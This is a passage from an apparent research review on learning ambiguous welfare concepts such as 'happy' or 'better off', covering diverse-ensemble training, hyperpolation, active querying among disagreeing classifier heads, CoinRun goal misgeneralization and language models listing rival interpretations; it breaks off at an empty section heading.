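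These theorems concern labelled data, and the proof that the method fails when there is no variation uses a linear model with bell-shaped noise. The theorems apply to disagreeing heads only by analogy. They also assume that the stable feature is the one people want. If annotators in every country called people "happy" because they smiled, smiling would be the stable feature and the method would discard satisfaction.

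### Lives unlike any in the data

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) has terms for how far a new case lies from the data. Suppose each person has one score from 0 to 10 for feelings and another for satisfaction, and the two scores are equal for everyone in the labelled data. On a graph, these people lie on a diagonal line. Predicting the label for someone who falls between two of them is interpolation. Predicting it for someone further along the line, more cheerful and more satisfied than anyone in the data, is extrapolation. The new parent, who might score 1 for feelings and 9 for satisfaction, is off the line, and Ord calls predictions for such cases hyperpolation.

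The formal definitions depend on whether the new point can be written as a weighted sum of the data points, with weights that add up to 1. The task is interpolation if this can be done without negative weights, extrapolation if it requires negative weights, and hyperpolation if it can't be done at all.

Under complete correlation, every conflict case therefore requires hyperpolation from the labelled data. Disagreement training can still handle the new parent, because the unlabelled diaries include people like her. It has much more trouble with a dimension that never varies in either the labelled data or the diaries.

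In Nozick's experience machine example, let $x$ be how good a person feels, and let $z$ be 1 if her experiences come from real events and 0 if a machine produces them. Every diary ever written has $z = 1$, so a reading that scores a life as $x$ and one that scores it as $x \times z$ agree about every diary. But if someone spends her life in the machine and feels wonderful, the first reading gives her 10 and the second gives her 0. A 200-year life is also unprecedented, but judging it is extrapolation because lifespans already vary.

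Ord argues that hyperpolation is sometimes possible. Suppose that scientists measure a curve and find that it fits

$$f(x) = \cos\sqrt{x^2 + 400}.$$

The 400 in $\cos\sqrt{x^2 + 400}$, which looks arbitrary, could be the square of a second coordinate, $y$, fixed at 20 in all the measurements. The curve would then be a slice through a circular ripple, $\cos\sqrt{x^2 + y^2}$, which has a simpler formula. Infinitely many other surfaces also contain the curve, so the ripple's simplicity is a reason to prefer it but doesn't prove that it is correct.

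Labels for "better off" show no obvious counterpart to the 400. Without such a clue, the simplest option is what Ord calls nearest-neighbour hyperpolation, which ignores the new dimension and sets $f(x, z) = f(x)$. Applied to the first of the two readings, this would give the person in the machine a 10, so a default that looks neutral would favour the hedonist's side of a philosophical dispute.

A more promising approach is to look for mild versions of the unprecedented case. The deceived spouse's happiness rests partly on something false, so his case adds a little variation along the same dimension as the machine. With enough cases like his in the unlabeled data, judging the machine would become extrapolation. Ord leaves open whether a few examples just outside the familiar range would help machine-learning models much, and notes that these models often fail badly on inputs unlike their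 training data.

The terms "extrapolation" and "hyperpolation" are useful only when applied to a few meaningful features, which somebody has to choose. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that with more than 100 dimensions, a new point almost never falls between the existing ones. By that standard, classifying even a typical photograph is extrapolation. A large, noisy collection of photographs also varies at least a little in every pixel, so hardly anything would count as hyperpolation. We therefore couldn't tell from the raw numbers that the machine is a new kind of case.

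### Heads that disagree about the wrong thing

Even when the evidence and the conflict cases are both present, the heads may learn something else. This depends heavily on the network's architecture (how its parts connect) and its pretraining (what it learned before this task). In tests by Benoit and colleagues on the birds and household objects, the second-best combination of architecture and pretraining scored 10 to 20 percentage points below the best.

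No combination was best on both datasets. Performance on ordinary image recognition was also a poor guide. The network that did best on ImageNet did much worse than others with both methods, and the one that came third on ImageNet failed completely with DivDis. Someone looking for unknown readings of "better off" would have no labelled conflict cases to use in choosing a network.

Benoit and colleagues showed how this happens in the experiment where changing the unlabeled images reversed which of two networks succeeded. They sorted ten kinds of photographed object into two groups of five, and the intended rule was to tell the two groups apart. They also chose two unintended rules, one that a plain network learns easily and one that a convolutional network tends to learn. All three rules gave the same answer on every labeled image.

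On the unlabeled images, the unintended rule that the plain network tends to learn always contradicted the intended rule, while the one that the convolutional network tends to learn contradicted it only half the time. D-BAT trains a second model to give opposite answers to the first on these images, so the plain network's second model learned the intended rule, but the convolutional network's scored not far above chance. Swapping the roles of the two unintended rules reversed the result. As the researchers gradually shifted from the first set of images to the swapped set, the convolutional network's accuracy rose steadily while the plain network's fell.

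The same could happen with diaries. If one network first learns to detect cheerful words and another first learns to detect short sentences, the same unlabeled entries could lead the first to the life-as-wanted reading and the second to one that no person would recognise. This is an inference from an experiment on images, which Benoit and colleagues ran only with D-BAT.

Daniels and colleagues list disagreement over unrelated features as one of two fundamental limitations of ACE. They suggest penalizing the distance between the network's internal descriptions of labelled and unlabelled inputs, which would discourage a head from relying on formatting differences between two collections of diaries. But if only the new collection contains exhausted people who love their lives, the same penalty could remove the features that distinguish them from the network's descriptions.

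### Do welfare concepts have natural boundaries?

Heads can also learn a blend of two readings. Daniels and colleagues argue that ACE makes this less likely, because training heads to be confident about the entries it selects tends to move the boundary between "happy" and "not happy" into regions where few inputs lie. They assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie in such regions too. They support this with the natural abstractions hypothesis, which holds that many different learners will arrive at the same high-level concepts because the world is organised that way.

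Cars and trucks may fit this assumption, but it is less clear that satisfaction does. If people's satisfaction follows a single bell curve, the density is highest in the middle, about 7.4 times the density two standard deviations away. A method designed to put boundaries in sparse regions would tend to move the line between "satisfied" and "dissatisfied" toward one of the extremes.

Even two real groups may have no gap between them. If the groups are the same size and form bell curves of equal spread, the combined curve dips in the middle only when their averages are more than two standard deviations apart. On a 0-to-10 scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 within each group, the averages would have to differ by more than three points. These calculations assume idealised curves, and a network's internal representation of diaries could have gaps that a single survey score lacks.

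It is enough for ACE if pleasure and satisfaction are each natural concepts, even if "better off" isn't. Philosophers who disagree about the experience machine mostly agree on what a hedonist would conclude about it, so their dispute doesn't show that pleasure is an artificial category. Objective goods are a harder case, because philosophers dispute both which goods belong on the list and how much of each is enough.

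If the diaries formed four separate clusters, like the photographs in HappyFaces, the boundaries of all four readings would run between the clusters, so the gaps wouldn't determine which reading ACE learns either.

There is also evidence that confidence alone doesn't determine what a network learns. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted a trained image classifier to unlabeled, blurred photographs using a method that makes its answers more confident. Five runs with different random seeds ended with nearly the same entropy, a measure of how unsure the answers are (0.241 to 0.249), but accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The experiment didn't involve ACE, which is also constrained by labels and a second head.

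### Generating the missing cases

If the data lacks conflict cases, perhaps a program can make them. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, tried this with a method called DiffDiv. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture. The method has three steps:

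1. Train the diffusion model on the labelled images, in which all the features are completely correlated.
2. Stop its training early and generate 3,000 images.
3. Train a set of classifiers to fit the labels on the real images and disagree on the generated ones.

The timing of the second step matters. At first the generator produces images that don't resemble the data. Later it produces recognisable images with some new combinations of features, such as a heart in a colour that no heart had in the training set. With more training it reproduces the familiar combinations almost perfectly, and the new ones become rare.

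Scimeca and colleagues identified these stages on coloured shapes with a classifier trained on every combination, which someone looking for unknown readings wouldn't have. They suggest tracking the classifiers' accuracy and diversity instead.

They trained 100 networks at a time with each of five disagreement losses. Without a disagreement loss, every network relied on the same shortcut. The table shows the largest share of networks that relied mainly on another feature under any of the five losses.

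| Images and shortcut | Disagreement on generated images | Disagreement on real images with new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes: colour | 11% | 16% |
| Faces: ethnicity | 23% | 38% |
| Celebrity faces: pale skin | 9% | 14% |

Most networks kept the shortcut, although Scimeca and colleagues conclude that their method is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts. With the loss adapted from DivDis, the shares of networks that dropped it were only 6%, 2% and 0% for generated images. For the best results on generated images, accuracy on ordinary images also fell, from 100% to about 78% on the shapes, from 92% to 82% on the faces, and from 86% to 65% on the celebrities.

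Seeing rival readings takes only one good classifier for each, so nine networks out of 100 could still be useful. But on the coloured shapes, nearly all the networks that did not rely on colour relied on size. At most 2% relied on shape and at most 2% on orientation.

Later research on diffusion models gives reasons for caution. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained models to draw circles with radii from 5 to 20 pixels. The models could usually draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels, but failed at 27 and above. Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to how far they could extrapolate. For new combinations, such as an unseen pairing of colour and shape, the number of different combinations in the training set mattered more than the number of images.

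When two yes-or-no features are completely correlated, the data contains only two of their four combinations, which is close to the worst case for such a model. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports that accuracy on unseen combinations falls as researchers hold out more of them, and that adding more images helps little.

Another approach is to learn each change separately and then combine them. If $P_0$ describes ordinary cases, and $P_1$ and $P_2$ describe cases with only the first or only the second change, then under certain assumptions cases with both changes follow

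$$P_{12}(x) \propto \frac{P_1(x)\,P_2(x)}{P_0(x)}.$$

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation* (Soiffer, Squires and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard diffusion models often fail to generate combined cases that are rare in all the training sets. Small errors in what the model has learned become large errors in the images, and a recent correction technique can make them worse. The psychologist's diaries don't even contain the separate cases to combine, because no entry has pleasant feelings without satisfaction, or satisfaction without pleasant feelings.

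DiffDiv could probably make conflict cases for a label that depends on visible parts of an image, such as a smile and a printed word. Diaries would be harder, because a generator trained on the psychologist's collection would have to write a coherent entry by someone who is miserable and has the life she wants. If it mixed familiar sentences carelessly, the entry would contradict itself. The generator would also have no examples to draw on for life in an experience machine. Scimeca and colleagues tested DiffDiv only on shapes and faces, so these claims about welfare labels rest on argument rather than experiment.

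### Disagreeing on the hard examples

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* avoids the need for new data by asking the classifiers to disagree on difficult labelled examples. In each batch, example $n$ gets the weight

$$\alpha_n = \frac{\ell_n}{\bar{\ell}^{\,2}},$$

where $\ell_n$ is the cross-entropy of the classifiers' combined answer for that example and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average over the batch. Suppose that three diaries have a loss of 0.1 and a fourth has a loss of 1.7. The average is 0.5, so the weights are 0.4 for the first three and 6.8 for the fourth. The program multiplies D-BAT's agreement penalty by these weights. Early in training every loss is high, which keeps the weights low until the classifiers have learned something. To save computation, the program compares only one random pair of classifiers per batch and trains only the last two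 layers of each network.

This made the method practical for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. Averaging the answers of five classifiers gave 48.7% accuracy on drawings, cartoons and other unusual pictures of familiar objects, compared with 46.5% for ordinary networks trained with varied settings. With 50 classifiers, the figures were 53.8% and 48.5%. Judged by the best single classifier in each set, the method did about as well as the best alternatives. The single-classifier result matters more for finding readings, because averaging hides the classifiers' disagreement.

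Strong disagreement can also be worthless. In one version, the five classifiers gave five different answers to nearly every slightly damaged image, but they did the same with ordinary images, and accuracy on those fell to 1%. A milder version kept 82.9% accuracy. A drawing of a cowboy hat was among the images that divided the classifiers most, and "comic book" was also a reasonable label for it, so the method can find real ambiguity.

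For welfare labels, the method's usefulness depends on whether the labelled data contains any conflict cases. Suppose the psychologist's collection includes a few new parents labelled "happy". Classifiers that rely on feelings would get them wrong and have high losses, so the method would concentrate disagreement on these entries. The ordinary part of the loss would meanwhile push every classifier toward the psychologist's answer. If the correlation is complete, there are no such entries, and the hardest diaries would be the badly written, mislabelled or unusually subtle ones. The method doesn't create new examples, so it can't supply a combination missing from the data.

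Blurring the training images, as in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, has a different drawback for this purpose. It weakens the evidence of both the smile and the feeling behind it, but doesn't show one without the other.

Khanzadeh and colleagues start with two candidate models and look for the least resource-intensive intervention on which they disagree. An engineer could similarly change one fact in a diary at a time, such as how well the writer slept, until a feelings head and a life-as-wanted head gave different answers. This would produce conflict cases for readings the engineer already has, but the search needs two readings to start.

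## How does a person choose once the classifiers disagree?

Suppose training has produced one head that tracks pleasant feelings and another that tracks whether a life is going as the person wants. Both heads fit the psychologist's diaries perfectly, so choosing between them requires new information. This choice is the disambiguate stage of DivDis. Someone can label the inputs on which the heads disagree most, label a random sample, or look at what each head responds to without labelling anything.

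### Labelling the disputed entries

Lee and colleagues usually label the most disputed inputs, which they call active querying. The program gives each unlabeled input $x$ the score

$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the probability that head $i$ gives to "happy". If the feelings head gives the new parent 5% and the other head gives her 95%, they are 0.9 apart. On an entry where everything is going well, the heads might give 95% and 97%, which are only 0.02 apart. A person labels the highest-scoring inputs, usually 16 of them, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right.

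With random querying, the person can label entries before training starts, but many of the labels go to entries on which the heads agree. On the images that joined a digit and a vehicle, one label chosen by active querying was enough to find the better head, while random querying worked with 32 labels.

Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that learn from the new labels directly. One adds labelled conflict cases to the ordinary training set. The other trains an ordinary network, then refits its last layer on new labels balanced across the groups. On the completely correlated bird and celebrity photographs, DivDis with 4 labels did better than either method with 128. DivDis used its labels only to choose between two finished heads, while the other methods had to learn a different rule from theirs. DivDis had also trained on unlabelled photographs, so its advantage doesn't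 come only from using labels for selection.

For random querying, Lee and colleagues prove that the best of $N$ heads wins with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of labels is

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the gap between the error rates of the best two heads. The proof uses the fact that a head's error on a large random sample is unlikely to be far from its true error. If every head's measured error is within $\Delta/2$ of its true error, the best head has the lowest measured error.

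The number of labels needed depends much more on the gap than on the number of heads. For a 5% risk of a wrong choice and a gap of 50 percentage points, the formula gives 36 labels for two heads and 54 for twenty. With two heads and a gap of 10 points, it gives 877.

The diaries would produce a 10-point gap if one entry in ten were a conflict case and one of the two heads were always right. But 877 is a worst-case figure that allows for heads with scattered errors. If the heads had learned their readings perfectly, one conflict case would settle the choice, and 29 random entries would include at least one about 95% of the time. Active querying would then need only one label, but the formula doesn't cover it because the most disputed entries aren't a random sample.

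### Choosing among many heads

With more than two heads, the most disputed inputs can be redundant. Suppose four heads have learned the expression, pleasure, satisfaction and objective-goods readings of "doing well". Among the six invented people described earlier, the new parent and the gambler get the highest scores because each splits the heads two against two. But both split them the same way, with expression and pleasure on one side and satisfaction and objective goods on the other. If a person labels the new parent "doing well", only the satisfaction and objective-goods heads remain, and the gambler's label can't help choose between them. The deceived spouse would be a better second question because those two heads disagree about that case.

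*Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) presents CODA, a method for choosing questions one at a time. CODA estimates the probability that each classifier is the most accurate. For every unlabeled input, it calculates how much a label would be expected to reduce the uncertainty about which classifier is best. A person labels the input with the largest expected reduction, and CODA updates its estimates.

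Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 tasks, each with 9 to 240 existing classifiers to choose from. More than half the time, CODA found a classifier within a percentage point of the best using fewer than 25 labels. It beat all the earlier methods on 18 tasks. Querying the input that most divided the classifiers was the best method on three tasks, but on one task with sketches it accumulated nearly four times as much error over 100 labels as random querying did.

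CODA might work less well with heads trained to disagree. It first rates each classifier by how closely it matches the consensus. If nine heads out of ten track feelings, the consensus is that the new parent is unhappy, and the one head that tracks her satisfaction starts with a low rating. Labels can correct this, but it may take a while. CODA also aims for overall accuracy. If fewer than 1% of diaries are conflict cases, the feelings head and the life-as-wanted head are within a percentage point of each other in accuracy, so choosing either would count as a success. The 26 tasks didn't test either concern, because they didn't use heads trained to disagree.

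CODA did worse than random querying on a few tasks, with the largest gap on one called CoLA. There it underestimated how unequal the classes were and came to select a classifier that gave every input the same answer. Welfare labels could cause a similar problem in a population where nearly everyone counts as "happy".

### Choosing without new labels

A heat map shows which parts of an image most influenced a classifier's answer. Lee and colleagues made heat maps for two heads trained on the digit-and-vehicle images. Both heads gave the same answer on a labelled image, but the maps showed that one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the label was supposed to describe the vehicle could choose the correct head from that one image, without labelling anything new. A program could compare the heat maps automatically if somebody had already outlined the relevant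 objects.

This works because the digit and the vehicle are in different places. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) discusses a related technique that divides images into segments and groups similar ones. The technique could reveal that a classifier relies on a tag in the image, but not that it relies on blur, which has no location. Location may not separate readings of "happy" either. A head that detects smiles and a head that detects the feelings behind them might both highlight the mouth. In a diary, the feelings head and the life-as-wanted head might both highlight "I couldn't be happier."

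Another option is to show a person whole examples. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, in *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, demonstrated this with an old and probably untrue story about the Pentagon. In the story, a network trained to find tanks in photographs learns to detect the weather instead, because all the tank photographs were taken in similar weather. Leask and colleagues recreated the mistake by training a classifier on tanks in bright light and forests in dim light. It separated the training images perfectly and failed on new ones.

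Their program then used unlabeled images to produce a second classifier. To show how the two differed, they picked the image that the old classifier most clearly called a tank and the new one called a forest, and the image with the opposite answers. For a brightness classifier and a tank classifier, these would be a bright forest and a dimly lit tank. Leask and colleagues report that the two images were enough to show what each classifier relied on. They gave no accuracy figures and left the method's details to a later paper.

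Such a pair gives a person more to think about than a bare label does. It might show the psychologist that "happy" has two readings, which she may not have noticed when she marked the diaries. But two diaries differ in many ways. If one is from an exhausted new mother and the other from a cheerful man who hates his career, a reader might wrongly conclude that the classifiers disagree about parenthood. Seeing several pairs would make this mistake less likely.

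### CoinRun and later work

The CoinRun experiment described earlier used a pair of images to choose between its two candidate goals, reaching the coin and going right. Armstrong and colleagues proposed showing a person two images, one that scored highly for each goal. Choosing between two images supplies one bit of information. The program then trained for another 100,000 steps on the chosen goal.

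The standard agent scored slightly higher than a rule that kept moving right. Armstrong and colleagues attributed this lead to the agent's skill at avoiding obstacles, because it ran past coins and then jumped against the right-hand wall. The human choice added about six percentage points to the score of the agent that pursued the average of both goals. The choice was easy because the aim of the game is clearly to get the coin.

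For the published version of ACE, Daniels and colleagues suggest using a few labels from the new data to choose a head. But in their main comparison they used the test answers to match heads to readings, so the scores measure the quality of the heads, not how easily a person could have chosen one.

Other researchers have tried to solve the CoinRun problem without a set of candidate goals. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let an ordinary agent ask an expert program for its next move whenever it was unsure. This helped, but asking at random moments helped more. The agent mostly asked after it had reached the right-hand wall, when it had already missed the coin.

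To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the new levels to decide when the agent should ask. One program, which received the game's images, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which received only the agent's internal description of the images, asked less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), and mainly asked near ledges. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal description didn't represent the coin at all, so the agent's uncertainty could not signal that the coin had moved.

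*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) changes the training levels instead of asking for help. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets and the best reward possible. An agent that has learned to go right has high regret on any level where the coin is elsewhere, so training that selects high-regret levels will tend to expose the mistake. The paper proves that an agent can learn the wrong goal if it nearly maximises average reward, but not if it nearly minimises its worst-case expected regret. In simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. The approach needs a correct reward for every level that training might generate. That is possible in a game where a program can check whether the agent has the coin, but no program can check whether the new parent is better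 off.

### Does uncertainty lead to the right questions?

Active learning means choosing which examples to label. Most methods use one classifier and select the inputs it is least sure of. This can fail when the classifier relies on a shortcut, such as the background of a photo. It may be confident that a waterbird photographed on land is a land bird, so the method never selects that photo. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the method can instead select inputs that are difficult for the classifier but that it already labels correctly.

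They also analyse a linear classifier that uses both the intended feature and the shortcut. On conflict cases the two features pull in opposite directions, so the classifier is less sure of these cases on average. Individual scores are noisy, though. If a share $\delta$ of the unlabeled inputs are conflict cases, their share among the inputs selected for labelling is

$$\frac{\delta R}{\delta R + 1 - \delta},$$

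where $R$ is how many times likelier a conflict case is to be selected than any other input. With $\delta$ = 10% and $R$ = 3, a quarter of the questions are about conflict cases. For half of them to be, $R$ would have to be 9, or 99 if conflict cases were 1% of the data. For any given classifier in this model, $R$ has a ceiling. If the classifier ignores the intended feature completely, the same equations give $R$ = 1, which is no better than choosing at random. A diary classifier that used only feelings would be in this position.

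Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues reduce the noise by averaging uncertainty over all the inputs from each source, such as a hospital or a camera, and requesting labels for inputs from the most uncertain source. On coloured digits, this method needed 67 labels to reach 60% accuracy on the worst group. Choosing the most uncertain individual images needed 350 labels, and choosing images at random never reached 60%.

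Ordinary uncertainty can still help choose which examples to label, particularly with networks already trained on other data. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) found that such networks needed up to five times fewer labels with uncertainty-based querying, because it picked examples that separated the possible tasks. Networks without this pretraining gained nothing or did worse. In *Cumulative Meta-Learning from Active Learning Queries for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Chew and Wang, 2026), conflict cases made up between 30% and 54% of the examples chosen by three standard methods, compared with 3.6% for random querying.

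In Chew and Wang's experiments, the training method mattered even after conflict cases had been found. They began with 4,500 labelled examples and added 500. When they simply mixed the new examples in, accuracy on the digit-and-vehicle conflict cases reached only about 41% with any of the three methods. They explain that the old examples outweigh the new ones, and that a large network can memorise a few exceptions without changing its rule. Their own training method, which uses each new batch to test how well the network generalises, raised accuracy to between 53% and 69%. Choosing a head avoids both problems, because the heads are already fixed and the old examples don't affect the choice.

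Whether disagreement finds better questions than uncertainty depends on why the classifiers disagree. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues tested a score based on disagreement among versions of one network with different parts randomly switched off, and it did worse than averaging by source. These versions learn from the same labels with the same simplicity bias, so they can all be confidently wrong together. Heads trained to disagree can do better. Even if the feelings head and the life-as-wanted head are each certain about the new parent, her entry gets the highest score because they give opposite answers.

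The protection covers only readings that some head has learned. A feelings head and a satisfaction head would both confidently classify the deceived spouse as happy. Because they agree, the program would never refer his case to the person choosing, and nobody would find out that this person cared about objective goods.

Disputed inputs can also be outliers. *A Survey on Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2018) warns of this for both querying by uncertainty and querying by disagreement among several models, because both judge each example in isolation. In a collection of diaries, the most disputed entries could be song lyrics or sarcastic jokes. A person could label them, but the labels would do little to show which head is right for sincere entries. One precaution would be to group similar entries, find the groups with the most disagreement, and ask about a typical member of each. Averaging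 by source works in much the same way, though nobody seems to have tried it with disagreeing heads.

### When the label is "happy"

In the image experiments, an answer key supplied the labels for choosing a head. There is no answer key for "happy", and the person answering may want a reading that no head has learned.

Suppose the psychologist thinks people are happy only if they feel good *and* have the life they want. The program shows her 16 disputed entries, 12 from people like the new parent and 4 from cheerful people whose lives have gone wrong. She marks all 16 "not happy". The feelings head is right about the 12, and the life-as-wanted head is right about the 4. DivDis keeps the feelings head, which scores 75%, even though it will label every cheerful person with an unwanted life "happy", and she disagrees with that label. With eight of each, the heads would have tied.

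Her answers contained what the program needed, but it used them only to count points. Looking at the two kinds of conflict case separately reveals which of the four readings she has in mind:

| Her label for pleasant feelings only | Her label for a life as wanted only | Her reading |
|---|---|---|
| happy | not happy | "Feels good" |
| not happy | happy | "Life as wanted" |
| not happy | not happy | "Both" |
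| happy | happy | "Either" |

An engineer could then build her reading from the two single-feature heads. With four features, 14 answers would be enough to pick out one of the 16,384 possible readings. This assumes an accurate head for every feature, an example of every combination of features, and a person who applies one rule without mistakes. Daniels and colleagues don't test a way to learn such a reading from a person's answers.

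Different people may not use the same rule. Suppose that 60% of a population hold the life-as-wanted reading and 40% the feelings reading, and that 16 people drawn at random each label one disputed entry. The minority's reading would win about 14% of the time, and the heads would tie another 14% of the time. With more labels, the majority's reading would win more reliably, but the program would then apply that reading to everyone. If the program recorded who gave each label, an engineer could choose a different head for each person. *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, the method that attaches 100 heads to a language model, already does something similar with a user's preferences.

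The choice also depends on what the labeller can see. Strangers' emotion labels often differ from the writer's own, so a stranger who labels the disputed diaries may judge them by their tone. Those labels would then favour whichever head best tracks tone, even if the engineer wanted one that tracks the writer's feelings.

Some people will have no settled answer. The psychologist might say that whether the new parent is happy depends on why someone wants to know. A clinic screening for exhaustion needs the feelings reading, while a study of whether people regret having children may need the other one. If the program accepts only "happy" or "not happy", a hesitant guess about one woman becomes the rule for everyone like her. If it also accepts "it depends", the engineer could keep both heads and let the user of the classifier choose between them. A system that has to act without the user's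 choice could aim at both readings, as one agent did in CoinRun. For example, it could arrange for someone to take the baby for a night, which would help the new parent feel better without taking away the life she hoped for.

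## Can language models supply readings that disagreement training misses?

A person can choose only a reading that some head has learned. To find others, an engineer could ask a language model what "happy" or "better off" might mean. The model could list definitions and write conflict cases for them, such as a diary entry by someone who is exhausted but has the life she wants.

### What each route can find

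People have written a great deal about well-being, so a language model can describe hedonism, desire theories and hybrid theories without seeing any diaries. It can include readings that no diary would separate, such as those that disagree about Nozick's experience machine. It can also describe a relation between features, such as taking pleasure *in* one's friendships, which a person couldn't build from a pleasure head and a friendship head.

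Disagreement training starts from the data, so it can find cues that nobody would think to write down. For example, image classifiers relied on a Chinese watermark to recognize cartons, though few people would mention one if asked to define "carton".

| What might decide the label | Disagreeing heads | A language model's list |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant feelings or a life as wanted | Can find it if the new diaries contain conflict cases | Can find it |
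| Whether experiences are real | Can't find it, because no diary comes from an experience machine | Can find it |
| Pleasure taken in one's friendships | Could find it only if a network learned the relation from the text | Can find it |
| Mentions of other people, an accident of this collection | Can find it | Would probably miss it without seeing the diaries |

These entries rest on argument; no published study seems to have tested either route on realistic welfare labels. HappyFaces came closest for disagreement training, but its two readings were a smile and a printed word. The closest work for language models is *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025), but its researchers chose the two readings, happiness and life satisfaction, in advance and used a language model to label social media posts separately for each.

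### How complete are the lists?

When a question has two readings, language models usually answer only one of them. Xu, Lin and Ma (2026) tested this in *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So*, using questions that models answer by writing a database query. One question asks for the average rental price per day. If one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days, averaging the two daily prices gives $2.00, but dividing the average price by the average duration gives $1.50.

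For each of 204 such choices, Xu and colleagues wrote two questions that each asked plainly for one reading and a third that left the choice open. The prompt told the models to state their assumptions and add queries for other readings. Among the tests where a model could compute both readings separately, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave both for 58% of the open questions, GPT-6 Sol for 48%, Claude Haiku 4.5 for 31% and GPT-6 Luna for 15%. When a model missed a reading, it could usually compute it if asked directly (72% to 94% of the time, depending on the model).

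Asking the same model repeatedly didn't help much. On 55 of the tests, five separate queries from one model included both readings in at most 14 cases, while a single response from Sonnet that had to explain its assumptions included both in 34. The repeated queries behaved like an ordinary ensemble, whose members tend to share one reading. Simplicity may also play a part. On questions about ties and counting, the models' main answers mostly followed the convention of existing benchmarks, which also gave the simpler query. But the preference reversed on one benchmark's own questions, so simplicity can't be the whole explanation.

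Training language models to follow instructions may make them worse at supplying rival readings. *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most models became strongly biased toward one interpretation of ambiguous sentences after such training.

Researchers have tried several remedies:

- Xu and colleagues had the model first decide whether a question was open and list its readings, then answer each one separately. This covered every reading for 29 to 63 percentage points more of the open questions than a single answer did. A single answer can hardly ever cover two readings, so the method still missed many.
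- Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained models to list interpretations. They rewarded them for covering the valid ones when a request was ambiguous and for adding no spurious ones when it was clear.
- *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025) describes a second model that adds interpretations missing from the first model's list.

The two training methods need examples whose valid answers are already known, and nobody has an agreed set for "better off".

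*Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for questions closer to philosophy, such as whether we should fear death. A language model breaks the question into decisions, offers options for each, and checks that the options are distinct and complete. Fifteen people tried the system on philosophy, poetry or rules for AI behaviour, and reported that it helped them see the decisions behind an answer. Experts helped adapt the checks to each field, but a model that overlooked a reading when writing the options could overlook it again when checking them.

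Unlike the people asking about rental prices, the psychologist already suspects that "happy" is ambiguous, so she can ask for its readings directly.

### Writing the conflict cases

To measure how ambiguous a written policy is, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of policies to GPT-5 and asked for cases that complied with one and violated the other (*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*). An engineer could do the same with two definitions of "happy", asking for a case that fits the first but not the second, and then for the reverse. Twelve definitions make 66 pairs, so this would take 132 requests.

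Dong and colleagues then asked raters, some human and some simulated, whether each policy allowed each case. If the raters' average answer is $\bar{x}$, where 0 means "no" and 1 means "yes", their disagreement is

$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}).$$

The ambiguity score is 0 when everyone firmly agrees and 1 when the average is exactly one half. In one dataset, the researchers found that the ranking of policies by ambiguity settled well before they had used all 60 cases and 30 simulated raters, but they warn that this shows stability only within that pool of cases and raters. Language models produce less and less new material when asked repeatedly, so a list of readings could stop growing even though other readings remain.

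In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) produced cases on a much larger scale. They had models write more than 300,000 requests, each forcing a choice between two values from a list of 3,307. Twelve models differed substantially in their responses to more than 70,000 of these requests. Three models judged whether responses followed OpenAI's written rules. Any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time, partly because they interpreted the rules differently.

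Words about welfare are also ambiguous in such rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "minimize harm", which could cover only physical harm or also emotional and reputational harm.

Many of the cases that models write are poor. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) asked models for counterexamples to definitions of 20 concepts, including "friend" and "game". After each counterexample, a model repaired the definition and the process repeated. Five human judges considered 32% of a sample valid on average, while Claude Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same cases. Opus judged 69% of the first counterexamples valid, but only 17% to 30% of those written after five or more rounds. In longer runs with several models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 on average, but their rated accuracy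 stopped improving after about two rounds.

Newer models may do better, but for now the psychologist would probably get more from a few short rounds she checked herself than from fifty automatic ones.

### Checking the heads against a written list

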